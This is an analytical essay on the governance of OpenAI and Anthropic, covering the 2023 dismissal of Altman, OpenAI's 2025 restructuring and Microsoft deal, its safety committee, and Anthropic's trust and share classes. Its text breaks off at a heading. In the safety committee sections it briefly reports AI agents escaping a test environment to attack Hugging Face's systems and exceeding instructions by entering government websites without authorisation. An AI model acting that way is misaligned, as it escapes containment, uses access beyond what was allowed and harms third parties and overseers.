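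Most of the other evidence comes from the lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder, brought against OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft in 2024. Toner testified that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*). Murati said that Altman told one person one thing and another the opposite (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). McCauley and Sutskever also testified that he had lied to or misled people. Musk's lawyer put the four accounts to Altman, who said he did not agree with them (The Mendocino Voice).

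If the directors' accounts are right, they had a serious reason to act, because a part-time board can't supervise a company if the chief executive controls what information the directors get.

Sutskever's deposition is less kind to the way they went about it. He called the process "rushed" and the board "inexperienced". Much of his memo rested on what Murati had told him. It claimed, for example, that the start-up incubator Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Murati had this from another executive, Brad Lightcap, and Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. The memo also named people whom the board might want to interview, but Sutskever recalled no discussion among the directors about doing so. He hadn't expected the staff to feel strongly either way. (He still had a financial interest in OpenAI when he testified, and thought that the company was probably paying his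 lawyers.)

Microsoft moved quickly to protect its investment, according to Nadella's testimony. The American Bazaar reports that within a day of the dismissal, Microsoft had done the legal work for a subsidiary that could employ OpenAI's staff. It also reports that Microsoft estimated that matching their pay and equity would cost nearly $25 billion. That is almost twice what Microsoft had invested in OpenAI. Nadella wanted to hire Altman and Brockman partly to keep them from starting a new company or joining Google or xAI, Courthouse News reported. He also called the affair "amateur city" and said that the directors never gave him a clear explanation for the dismissal.

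Microsoft then tried to influence who would replace them on the board. In a text thread with Altman and Nadella, Microsoft's chief technology officer gave a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business, according to GeekWire's *'Strong, strong no'*. Nadella objected to her and another candidate because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He testified that Altman and other OpenAI insiders had asked for his views and that the board was free to ignore them. Microsoft suggested 13 or 14 candidates. None joined the board at first, but one, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, joined in March 2024. Microsoft also gained a non-voting observer seat after the crisis, which it gave up in July 2024 as competition authorities took an interest.

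The court never decided whether any of this had betrayed OpenAI's mission. In May 2026 a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case (Michigan Public, 2026). The jury applied a three-year limit and did not rule on the merits (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, though the judge said there was substantial evidence for the jury's finding (The Daily Record, *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). The suit produced a great deal of evidence about November 2023, but it came two and a half years too late for the board to use.

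### Did capital override the mission?

There is a good case that financial pressure led the board to reverse Altman's dismissal. A January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board had projected a $92 billion return on its $13 billion investment, so the company had a great deal to protect. OpenAI employees were about to sell shares at a price that probably depended on Altman's staying. Fan and Nguyen conclude that a backlash from investors and employees, driven by fear of instability rather than concern for safety, forced the board to reverse itself. Meyer (2023), in *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft*, judged the result by who gained from it.

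The directors never publicly described the dismissal as a choice between the mission and money. They cited a lack of candour, and WilmerHale's findings broadly support them on that. The staff signed a letter saying that the board had undermined the mission. Some of them surely cared about the share sale, but the letter doesn't show who signed for money, out of loyalty to Altman or out of fear for the work. Microsoft also got less than an owner would have, because it could only suggest directors to a board that could turn them down.

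The alternative explanation is that the board handled the dismissal badly. It had no successor who supported the decision, and within two days Murati, its main source of evidence, was working to reverse it. The board couldn't justify the decision even to Shear, whom it had chosen itself. Microsoft initially backed Murati, which suggests that it might have accepted a new chief executive if the staff had. A board with a documented case and a credible successor would probably have kept the support of many more of the 670 employees.

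But the directors had a reason for secrecy, because Sutskever thought Altman would defeat any attempt he heard about in advance, and interviewing executives or consulting Microsoft risked his finding out. The directors could have explained themselves much better after the vote, but it is harder to say how they could have prepared properly before it without losing the chance to act.

I think both explanations are partly right. Poor preparation probably explains why almost the whole staff turned against the board, but not why the board had to give in, because a company can sometimes survive a revolt if its employees have nowhere better to go.

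### Why the power to dismiss was not enough

Altman has said that the board could legally fire him but that "in practice it didn't quite work", which he called a governance failure, according to California Insider's *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*. When questioned by OpenAI's lawyer, he clarified that the old board had dismissed him, rehired him and appointed its own successors. The board therefore lost even though everyone followed the rules.

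A board's power over a company depends on what the company would keep if people objected to the board's decisions. A mining firm would still have its mine if staff quit over the dismissal of a popular chief executive, but OpenAI consisted mainly of researchers, models and computing power. The researchers could resign, and Microsoft supplied the computers and already had a licence to use the models. Microsoft could therefore have brought together almost everything OpenAI needed to build AGI, without the nonprofit's control or the profit cap.

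This made it very hard for the directors to hold out. At a meeting during the crisis, executives told them that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, which would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalls Toner answering that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with the mission. Many people found this shocking, but if a board will never accept the loss of the company, anyone who can credibly threaten to destroy it can make the board back down. Microsoft's offer weakened Toner's position, because if OpenAI had collapsed, the same people would have continued the work at a company that answered to its shareholders, perhaps after a delay of some months. Sutskever, who thought at the time that destroying OpenAI was definitely not consistent with the mission, voted to bring Altman back and later called the decision "a Hail Mary".

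The staff and the computing power mattered most in combination. Without an offer from Microsoft, employees who left would have had to split up among different employers or find another supplier with enough chips. If Microsoft had cut off computing power while the staff stayed loyal, the board could have looked for another cloud provider, though OpenAI's contracts might have made that slow. The directors already had all the votes they needed, but a second source of computing power might have helped them, as might a successor whom the researchers were willing to work for.

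## OpenAI's 2025 restructuring and its contract with Microsoft

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the business. The for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation (PBC), while the nonprofit would keep a minority stake and do charitable work in health care, education and science. Investors had pushed for such a change. Fried and Reiter report that SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, had made new funding conditional on OpenAI replacing its capped-profit company with one that had no cap.

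The plan also needed the consent of the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated, and California, where it holds assets, because they supervise charities. After talks with them, OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control and completed a different restructuring on 28 October 2025. The restructuring removed the cap on investors' profits, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still chooses the company's directors.

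### Why control does not depend on the Foundation's 26%

When the deal closed, the Foundation held 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation also has a warrant that will entitle it to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

Microsoft owned a slightly larger percentage of OpenAI than the Foundation did, but the Foundation controls the company through a separate class of shares, OpenAI's Class N stock. (Anthropic also has Class N stock, but it carries almost no votes.) Fried and Reiter explain from the charter that the Foundation has a majority of the votes in elections for directors as long as it owns a single Class N share. OpenAI can therefore sell new shares without weakening the Foundation's control, and the Foundation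 could sell its whole 26% and still choose every director. *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, a 2026 commentary by Bracy and Orson Aguilar, presents this as a risk that buyers of OpenAI's shares should know about.

Shareholders other than the Foundation have one power over the board. They can remove up to a third of the directors in any 12 months if holders of two-thirds of their votes agree. On the October 2025 stakes, and assuming one vote per share, that would take holders of about 49% of the company. Shareholders other than Microsoft and the Foundation held 47%, so removing a director this way would have required votes from both Microsoft and some of these shareholders.

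Fried and Reiter think this power to remove directors has little effect, because the Foundation can immediately fill the vacancy with someone of its choice. Not For Private Gain, a coalition critical of the restructuring, is more worried. Its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) warns that shareholders could remove individual directors who they think care too much about the mission. Both points seem right. Investors can't use the power to take over the board, but a director who knows they can remove her may become more careful about offending them.

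### What the attorneys general required

OpenAI's main commitments are in a memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with the nonprofit. Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists very similar conditions. The most important ones are these:

- The Foundation's board alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
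- On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only the mission, and may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation's board, and its chair may not be a director of the company. It can require safety measures, up to halting a release that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit.
- The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, to sell itself or its material assets, or to issue more Class N stock. The same applies to most new shares that would carry votes for directors.
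- The Foundation must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, or a material reduction in its Class N rights.

The second condition goes well beyond the balancing duty of an ordinary PBC. An OpenAI director who approves a dangerous release because it will make money breaches her duty. The charter also shields directors from any liability for following the rule, so shareholders who lose money when the board holds back a model would have little chance of suing successfully.

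Unlike an ordinary PBC, OpenAI also has an outside overseer who can enforce the rule. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. Not For Private Gain concludes that the attorneys general could in principle intervene if the safety committee let a dangerous model through for commercial reasons.

Investors cannot end the Foundation's control unless its board gives up the Foundation's Class N stock or consents to a change in the stock's rights. The memorandum gives California's attorney general three weeks' notice of such a proposal. It gives him no veto, but he keeps his ordinary powers over charities and could go to court. The memorandum ends only if OpenAI and the attorney general both agree in writing. The Foundation's control is therefore much less vulnerable to a hostile investor than to its own directors, who could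 give it up if they come to think it has outlived its purpose.

The attorneys general were mainly guarding against investors, and California's memorandum has no rule for how OpenAI should respond to government demands. Some of the protections would still apply. For instance, if the shares OpenAI has offered the US government carried votes for directors, the company would probably need the Foundation's approval to issue them. But the mission-only rule covers a military contract only if the contract raises a safety or security issue, and the directors would initially decide whether it does.

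### The AGI clause before and after

OpenAI's contract with Microsoft once gave the nonprofit a further protection by excluding AGI from Microsoft's licence. When the partnership began in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to pay for computing power. Microsoft could thus pay for much of the work and still not get AGI, if the nonprofit's board declared that OpenAI had built it.

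Deciding what counted as AGI was difficult. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the wording through successive announcements. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which is too vague to settle a dispute over billions of dollars. In December 2024 The Information reported that a 2023 agreement had used a financial test, under which OpenAI would have achieved AGI once its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Under that test, a clause meant to keep AGI away from investors would have taken effect only when OpenAI's systems could earn enough to pay them in full.

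Under the October 2025 contract, OpenAI would still declare AGI, but a panel of independent experts now had to verify it. Until that happened, Microsoft kept its exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and OpenAI could offer its API, the service through which other companies build on its models, only on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft could also use OpenAI's research (the confidential methods behind its models) until the panel verified AGI or 2030, whichever came first. Its licence to finished models and products lasted until 2032 and no longer excluded AGI.

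In February 2026 the two companies said that the definition of AGI and the process for declaring it had not changed. They revised the contract two months later. Under the terms that Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April, its licence to OpenAI's models and products still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud provider. It will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap, and these payments are "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

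Willison infers from that last phrase that the AGI clause no longer applies, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* states this as fact. They are probably right about most of the clause, but Microsoft's announcement did not mention the expert panel or the research rights, so the panel may still be able to end those rights early.

Suppose that OpenAI declares AGI in 2027. Under the original contract, a declaration by the nonprofit's board would have put the new system outside Microsoft's licence. The later contracts have different results:

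| Microsoft's right | October 2025 terms, panel confirms AGI | October 2025 terms, panel rejects the claim | April 2026 terms, whatever the panel decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence to models and products | Lasts to 2032, no longer exclusive | Lasts to 2032, still exclusive | Lasts to 2032, already non-exclusive |
| Use of research methods | Ends in 2027 | Lasts to 2030, unless the panel confirms a later claim | Not announced |
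| Azure's exclusive hold on the API | Ends in 2027 | Continues | Already over |
| Share of OpenAI's revenue | Ends | Continues | Continues through 2030, up to a cap |

Under the October terms, both companies would have had a lot of money at stake in the panel's decision. OpenAI would have had a reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft would have had a reason to hope the panel disagreed. The April terms remove most of that conflict, which should make it easier to judge honestly whether a system is AGI.

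But in every column of the table, Microsoft can use the 2027 system for about five more years. In October 2025, before the panel had judged anything, the nonprofit lost its power to keep AGI from Microsoft. Not For Private Gain calls this "a poignant loss", since OpenAI had promised that the nonprofit would govern AGI technologies and had created its commercial arm to pay for that goal.

It is hard to say how effective the original clause would have been, since no board ever used it. Using it would have meant denying Microsoft, OpenAI's main supplier of computing power, technology it had paid for. If the reported $100 billion test applied, Microsoft could also have spent years disputing whether OpenAI had reached AGI.

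The April revision also left OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft than it was in 2023, since it can now sell through other clouds as well as buy from them. Amazon's money helped persuade Microsoft to give up its exclusivity. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an advisory firm, reports that Amazon had planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and that Microsoft "made some noises" about disputing OpenAI's arrangement with Amazon's cloud but took no legal action. Microsoft's licence still matters in a crisis, though, because staff who left OpenAI for Microsoft, as they once threatened to, could keep working with OpenAI's models until 2032, including any that qualify as AGI.

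### The same people on both boards

The most common criticism of the new structure is that the Foundation is supposed to supervise the company, but mostly the same people run both. By October 2026 the Foundation had 11 directors, nine of whom also sat on the company's board. The other two were Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety and joined in September. Both attend the company's board meetings as non-voting observers.

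The memorandum gave OpenAI a year to appoint a second director who served only on the Foundation's board. *OpenAI Report Card*, a set of grades that critics published for the anniversary, criticizes OpenAI for appointing Christiano only about six weeks before the deadline and doing the bare minimum. That is a little harsh, because OpenAI did meet the condition and chose someone whose views on safety it could not easily ignore. But in July, ahead of a possible stock market listing in 2027, it had added two directors to both boards, David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). The proportion of directors with a duty to the company as well as the Foundation therefore hardly changed, from seven in eight to nine in 11.

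These directors must give the company's shareholders some consideration on everything except safety and security. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit tax law interviewed in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), thinks the settlement is much better than OpenAI's original plan, but says of directors on both boards that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". If they come to identify mainly with the company, the Foundation's right to dismiss them is a very weak check, because they would have to dismiss themselves.

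Some directors also have outside business interests. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, Altman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, held shares in the chip maker Cerebras when OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with it, and Bret Taylor, the board's chair, runs a company that is an OpenAI partner. The memorandum requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent but lets the board itself decide who qualifies.

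OpenAI responds that overlapping boards "avoid fragmented governance" and let the mission and commercial success advance together. This argument has some merit, since the board of 2023 learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, and directors who also run the company are less likely to miss such news. The overlap gives the Foundation better information but makes it somewhat less independent. Kolter's position is an attempt to get both information and independence. The memorandum entitles him to everything that the company's directors regularly receive, but he has only one vote on the Foundation's board.

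The Foundation's finances could also lead it to favour the company's commercial interests, since its 26% stake gives it a reason to want a high share price. The warrant adds to this incentive, and Not For Private Gain warns that it could bias the safety committee towards speed. At the valuation in the deal, a tenfold rise in the share price would make the company worth roughly $5 trillion, even before it issued any new shares. OpenAI doesn't regard the arrangement as a conflict of interest, and says it links the Foundation's resources to the value the company creates.

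### Whether the guardians are too weak or too strong

Fried and Reiter look at the same arrangement and worry about investors. They find OpenAI's 2019 and 2025 structures very similar, because mission guardians control the business in both. The directors now owe duties under PBC law, but these duties hardly protect investors, since the directors must ignore profit on safety questions and have wide discretion on everything else. Many AI projects raise some safety issue, so the committee's veto could cover much of the business. Gioino (2026) brought the paper to a wider audience that June in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*.

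A trust controls Hershey, the American chocolate maker, and a foundation controls Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug company. Defenders of OpenAI might cite both as successful companies under a charity's control, but Fried and Reiter reply that these charities mainly need their companies to make money. The Hershey trust uses its income to run a school, so a profitable chocolate business serves both the trust and the other shareholders. The OpenAI Foundation's mission, by contrast, may require it to turn down profitable work.

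But that contrast could fade. The Foundation has announced that it will spend $25 billion on curing diseases and making society resilient to AI, presumably using its OpenAI shares. If grants become its main activity, its directors will have much the same reason as Hershey's trustees to want higher profits. Investors would then be safer, but the public would lose some of the protection the attorneys general negotiated.

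The two criticisms are compatible, because one is about what the directors are allowed to do and the other is about what they are likely to do. Fried told Fortune that the current directors are "probably not going to do anything crazy", but that a structure has to work for decades and under successors who may be less agreeable. Gioino also writes that Altman selected the current board, but this cannot be true of every member, since D'Angelo voted to dismiss Altman in 2023 and remains on the board.

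Much also depends on terms that the public cannot read. Bracy points out that the company's charter doesn't define "safety and security decisions". The safety committee's powers come partly from an unpublished resolution that the nonprofit's board passed in September 2024. Critics know the committee can stop a release, but not whether it could also stop, for example, a training run that management wanted to continue. Not For Private Gain also criticizes the lack of explicit priority for the mission in matters such as lobbying, where it could easily conflict with commercial interests.

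OpenAI's charter promises that if another project that shares its values and takes safety seriously comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start helping it. The attorneys general considered this promise important, and the memorandum obliges the company to publish the charter, which describes its principles. But the promise is not in the company's certificate of incorporation, and according to Not For Private Gain, it would have to be there to bind OpenAI legally.

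During the restructuring, OpenAI also dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement. Critics see this as a sign of where the company is heading. Fried thinks the change will make little difference, because the attorneys general still require the Foundation to attend to safety and the committee keeps its veto. He is probably right about the legal position.

### Could OpenAI reopen the deal?

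Fried expects the real test to come when OpenAI sells shares to the public. He told Fortune that if investors will not pay a good price because of the structure, he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement. The memorandum allows this, since both parties can agree to end it, and OpenAI has already persuaded the same officials to accept the removal of the profit cap. Investors could prompt such a request just by offering less for the shares.

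Critics want the risks disclosed before that happens. Bracy belongs to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labour and philanthropic organisations. The coalition has asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, to pause OpenAI's listing or attach conditions until the company fully discloses how the Foundation's powers could affect investors. Disclosure could backfire, because investors who better understand that the Foundation can sacrifice their profits may pay less, which would give OpenAI stronger reasons to reopen the deal.

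For now, the officials do not look especially accommodating. California's attorney general has confirmed to the coalition that he is investigating OpenAI, and his office is also examining how OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment in July 2026 and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. But attorneys general are politicians who leave office, and a successor could take a different view of what the charity needs.

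OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone*, published with the restructuring, calls the result "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today". OpenAI has a fair case on formal powers, because Google DeepMind and xAI have no outside body with a right to stop a release, let alone one that state officials oversee.

### What the safety committee has visibly done

The committee had four members in November 2025, when Kolter spoke to the Associated Press for The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*. One was Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command. Altman had left the committee the year before. All the members except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so most of the committee had the same divided duties as the rest of the Foundation's directors.

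Kolter said that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had, and that it could "request delays of model releases" until OpenAI had put certain safeguards in place. The memorandum goes further and lets the committee *require* such measures. Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities, an internal advisory group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards. Stokel-Walker explains that Altman or someone he designates then ordinarily decides whether to release the model. The committee can intervene, but it has to know when to, and it gets most of its information from the company.

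Critics therefore want the committee to have more resources of its own. Not For Private Gain argued in November 2025 that the committee would need them to be effective, and a year later *OpenAI Report Card* doubted that a few part-time directors could do the job. Contrary to the *Report Card*'s claim, the memorandum has no clause obliging the Foundation to staff the committee properly. It does oblige the company to give the Foundation reasonable access to its employees, research and models free of charge, and if the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The committee could get a great deal of help this way, but it would come from OpenAI employees, who would have the same weakness as Google DeepMind's review councils.

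The committee had several occasions to use its powers in 2026. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* set out stronger safeguards and a more cautious pace of development. It cited the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be good enough at hacking to reach the "Critical" level in the Preparedness Framework. In September OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorisation. On 28 September it announced that it would hold back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

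There is little, if any, public evidence that the committee or the Foundation's board took part in these decisions. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, attributes the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra to concerns from OpenAI's researchers and quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont mentions neither the committee nor the Foundation. The Foundation's most visible act in those months was to appoint Christiano.

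The committee may have been active in private. Its deliberations are confidential, and managers who expect it to block a model have a reason to hold the model back themselves, so an effective committee could leave little public evidence of its work. But OpenAI's circumstances could explain a delay equally well. The company had just suffered an embarrassing security failure and faced investigations, and Altman was publicly calling for the industry to slow down. A company in that position might well delay a risky model even with an ordinary board.

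Management and the committee apparently wanted the same thing in 2026, so these events cannot show who would win if they disagreed. A better test would be a model that Altman wanted to release and the committee did not, preferably when a competitor was about to release something similar. Even then, outsiders might not hear of the disagreement, because the memorandum requires the company to report publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, but not to include how often the committee has demanded a change or stopped a release.

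## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and its share classes

Unlike the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has no claim on the company's profits, so it gains nothing when the share price rises. All seven of Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI, where Dario Amodei wrote most of the charter, and they wanted a different arrangement. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, worried investors and clients asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same could happen there. He told them it could not, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. His answer was reassuring for investors, but it also suggested that the trust might not be able to overrule Anthropic's management.

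### The design of 2023

Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the outside lawyers who drafted the trust, describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* as a "purpose trust". Its trustees must use their powers to see that Anthropic combines profit with its mission and with the interests of the people it affects, whereas most trusts exist to benefit particular people.

The trust has five voting trustees, none of whom may have a financial interest in Anthropic. The company's board chose the original five after a year-long search, as Anthropic explained in its 2023 announcement:

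- Neil "Buddy" Shah, head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, who chaired the trust
- Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute
- Kanika Bahl, head of Evidence Action, a development charity
- Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, which works on AI safety
- Zach Robinson, interim head of Effective Ventures US, a charity

Trustees serve one-year terms. The sitting trustees elect their successors and must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive first. Short terms make it easy to drop a trustee who does the job badly, but they also give each trustee very little security. The Federal Reserve, which Caputo uses as a model, gives its governors far longer terms.

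Anthropic's Class T stock gives the trust the power to elect and remove certain directors. The trust began with one of five board seats. It was due to gain a second and then a third as Anthropic raised more money, and to have a majority within four years regardless of fundraising. Trustees have a broad right to request information from the company, though the company may withhold some of it, for example to protect customers' confidential data. They also receive notice of certain major steps, such as the transfer of a majority of the shares.

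Anthropic wanted the trustees to think about extreme events and to make sure executives had reasons to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks rather than put speed to market first. It did not expect the trust to interfere with ordinary business.

### How stockholders could change the trust

The lawyers provided three ways to make a significant change to the trust:

- The trustees and the stockholders could agree to it.
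- The trustees and the directors could agree to it, but only until the trust gained the power to elect most of the board.
- A large enough supermajority of stockholders could impose it without the trustees' consent.

Morley and his co-authors call the stockholders' power to act alone a "failsafe" that protects investors from the trustees. The supermajority needed to use this power would grow over time. Anthropic reasoned that the trust was an experiment and was unlikely to be right at the first attempt, but that it should become harder to undo as the technology grew more powerful.

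Neither the lawyers nor the company gave the percentages. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* therefore argued that the trust might be quite subordinate to the stockholders. Amazon and Google perhaps held a large part of the shares, which might have made a supermajority easy to assemble. Stockholders might not even have needed to vote, since trustees might avoid upsetting investors who they knew could remove their powers. The author could think of almost no reason to keep the trust agreement secret unless its terms were weak.

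The argument about threats is good. OpenAI's directors gave way in a similar situation, even though nobody could outvote them. The inference from secrecy is weaker, because private companies keep many agreements confidential out of habit, and a company could find it as awkward to tell investors that its trust is strong as to tell the public that it is weak.

AI Lab Watch later obtained the company's charter from the State of Delaware. According to its follow-up, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an amendment that modified the trust needed approval from at least 75% of the board and a stockholder vote at a level called the "Transfer Approval Threshold". On a board of five, that meant four directors, so once the trust had elected three directors, no such amendment could pass without the support of at least two of those three. The certificate set the final stage of the trust's growth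 for 24 May 2027, or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, if that came sooner.

These terms protected the trust fairly well, and the author counted them as slightly good news. But they applied only to the certificate. Stockholders might have been able to weaken the trust through the trust agreement, a separate, unpublished document, without changing the certificate. The author was also uneasy about a clause that let the company and some long-standing stockholders "enforce" the trust. Someone independent told him the clause was normal in Delaware and would matter only if the trustees broke the rules. That is plausible, because a purpose trust has no beneficiaries who could sue.

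Fried and Reiter, who worry about guardians with too much power, consider the failsafe a strength. Fortune reported in June 2026 that they thought Anthropic's structure was better than OpenAI's because a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the trust. They mostly agree with AI Lab Watch about how the mechanism works, but disagree about whether investors or trustees are more likely to act unwisely.

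### A majority that came late and did not last

The trustees have been slow to use the powers they do have. They were supposed to elect their first director in the autumn of 2023, but did so only in May 2024, when they chose Jay Kreps, head of the data company Confluent. By then Matheny had left the trust, and so had Christiano, who was joining the US government's AI Safety Institute. AI Lab Watch complained that the trust had not replaced either of them.

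That May, TIME reported that the trust would have two of the five seats by July and three by November, since Anthropic had already passed the fundraising milestones. The majority took much longer. *The Trust*, an anonymous essay, dates it to 14 April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, became the fourth director elected by the trust. The board had grown to seven seats, so four made a majority. The essay names only three of the four, so its date deserves some caution, but its count matches the list in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. That list has Kreps, Narasimhan, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, and Chris Liddell, a former official in Trump's White House.

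Kreps resigned in May, which left the trust with three of the board's six directors. The other three were Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei, who is Anthropic's president, and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. The trust had still not filled the empty seat on 7 October, less than three weeks before Anthropic published its prospectus. Under the certificate then in force, the chief executive could break ties on the board, so for more than four months Dario Amodei would have had the deciding vote if the trust's directors had disagreed with the other three.

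The trust's main job is to elect directors, but for most of its existence it has elected fewer than it could. The trustees may have had good reasons. Suitable directors for a company this important are hard to find, especially ones without conflicts of interest, and a vacancy does no harm while the board agrees.

The trust's membership has also changed. Of the original five trustees, only Shah remained in October 2026. He served with Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was empty. Christiano, the original trustee who knew the most about AI safety, had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. thezvi concludes that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its members seem well able to recognise a badly run company, but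 they would probably need help to judge whether a particular model is too dangerous to release.

### Five classes of stock

Anthropic confidentially submitted a draft prospectus on 1 June 2026 and published a prospectus on 26 October. It amended the prospectus on 2 November and set a price range on 10 November. The shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November and opened at $111.50, about a third above the offer price.

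The public can buy only one of the five classes of stock described in the prospectus:

| Anthropic class | Holder | Votes on general matters | Special powers | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, 49.9% in total | None | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | None | Votes on certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% from a single share | None | No |
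| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Generally becomes Class A when sold to an unaffiliated buyer | Same as Class A |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects and removes most of the directors | No |

Class F was new. The founders had split their ownership fairly evenly, so none held a large stake, as The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* noted. Each had between 241 million and 246 million Class A shares, counting some options and other awards, according to prospectus figures in Financial Express. Together they held about 1.7 billion, or roughly an eighth of the shares outstanding at the listing. With those shares alone, they would have been an important group of shareholders, but others could easily have outvoted them.

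Special shares for founders are common. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. At many such companies, founders hold shares with extra votes but lose those votes if they sell. Anthropic's founders, however, can sell or give away nearly all their equity and still control 50.1% of the votes, and issuing new stock does not dilute that control. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, so in time they may hold a majority of the votes with a very small share of the profits.

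A founder who no longer gains much from a higher share price has less reason to release a model early. But he also loses less if he is wrong about the business, and the investors who bear the loss can't vote him out.

### How many people decide

Each founder who remains in the company that holds the Class F share has one vote on how to use it. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four of the seven therefore control the outcome of a general stockholder vote. If every other shareholder voted against them, they would still win 50.1% to 49.9%, before counting the founders' own Class A shares.

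The number of founders needed for a majority falls as founders leave. With five left, three could decide, and with three left, two could. Class F disappears once there have been fewer than three founders left for 90 days. If the founders can't reach a majority, the Class F votes split in the same proportions as the public's Class A votes, so the other shareholders decide. The founders have stayed together since they left OpenAI, and this rule gives them another reason to settle their differences in private.

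Stockholders hold a general vote to elect the three directors whom the trust does not choose and to decide on shareholder proposals. Delaware law also requires stockholders to approve most mergers and charter changes, but the board has to propose them. The founders can therefore block a sale of Anthropic, and so can the trust's directors if they vote together.

Five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic choose four of its seven directors. If they decide by simple majority, three trustees are enough, and three are still needed if one trustee seat is empty. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the trust has no direct power to dismiss Dario Amodei. Three trustees could still, in principle, get him replaced by electing four directors willing to do it, because four votes are a majority of the board.

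Amazon and Google have almost no formal say in Anthropic, despite their large stakes. They hold Class N stock, which carries votes only where the law requires them. In Delaware, that mainly means votes on charter amendments that would weaken the rights of that class. The shares would gain votes if sold to an unaffiliated buyer, but those votes would come out of the 49.9% that Class A holders share, leaving the founders' voting power unchanged. The Tech Portal reports that holders of more than 0.5% may have to wait up to a year after the listing before they can sell.

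Microsoft had no votes at OpenAI in 2023 either, but it strongly influenced how the crisis ended. Anthropic's share classes don't reduce its dependence on Amazon and Google for computing power.

### Who can override the trust now

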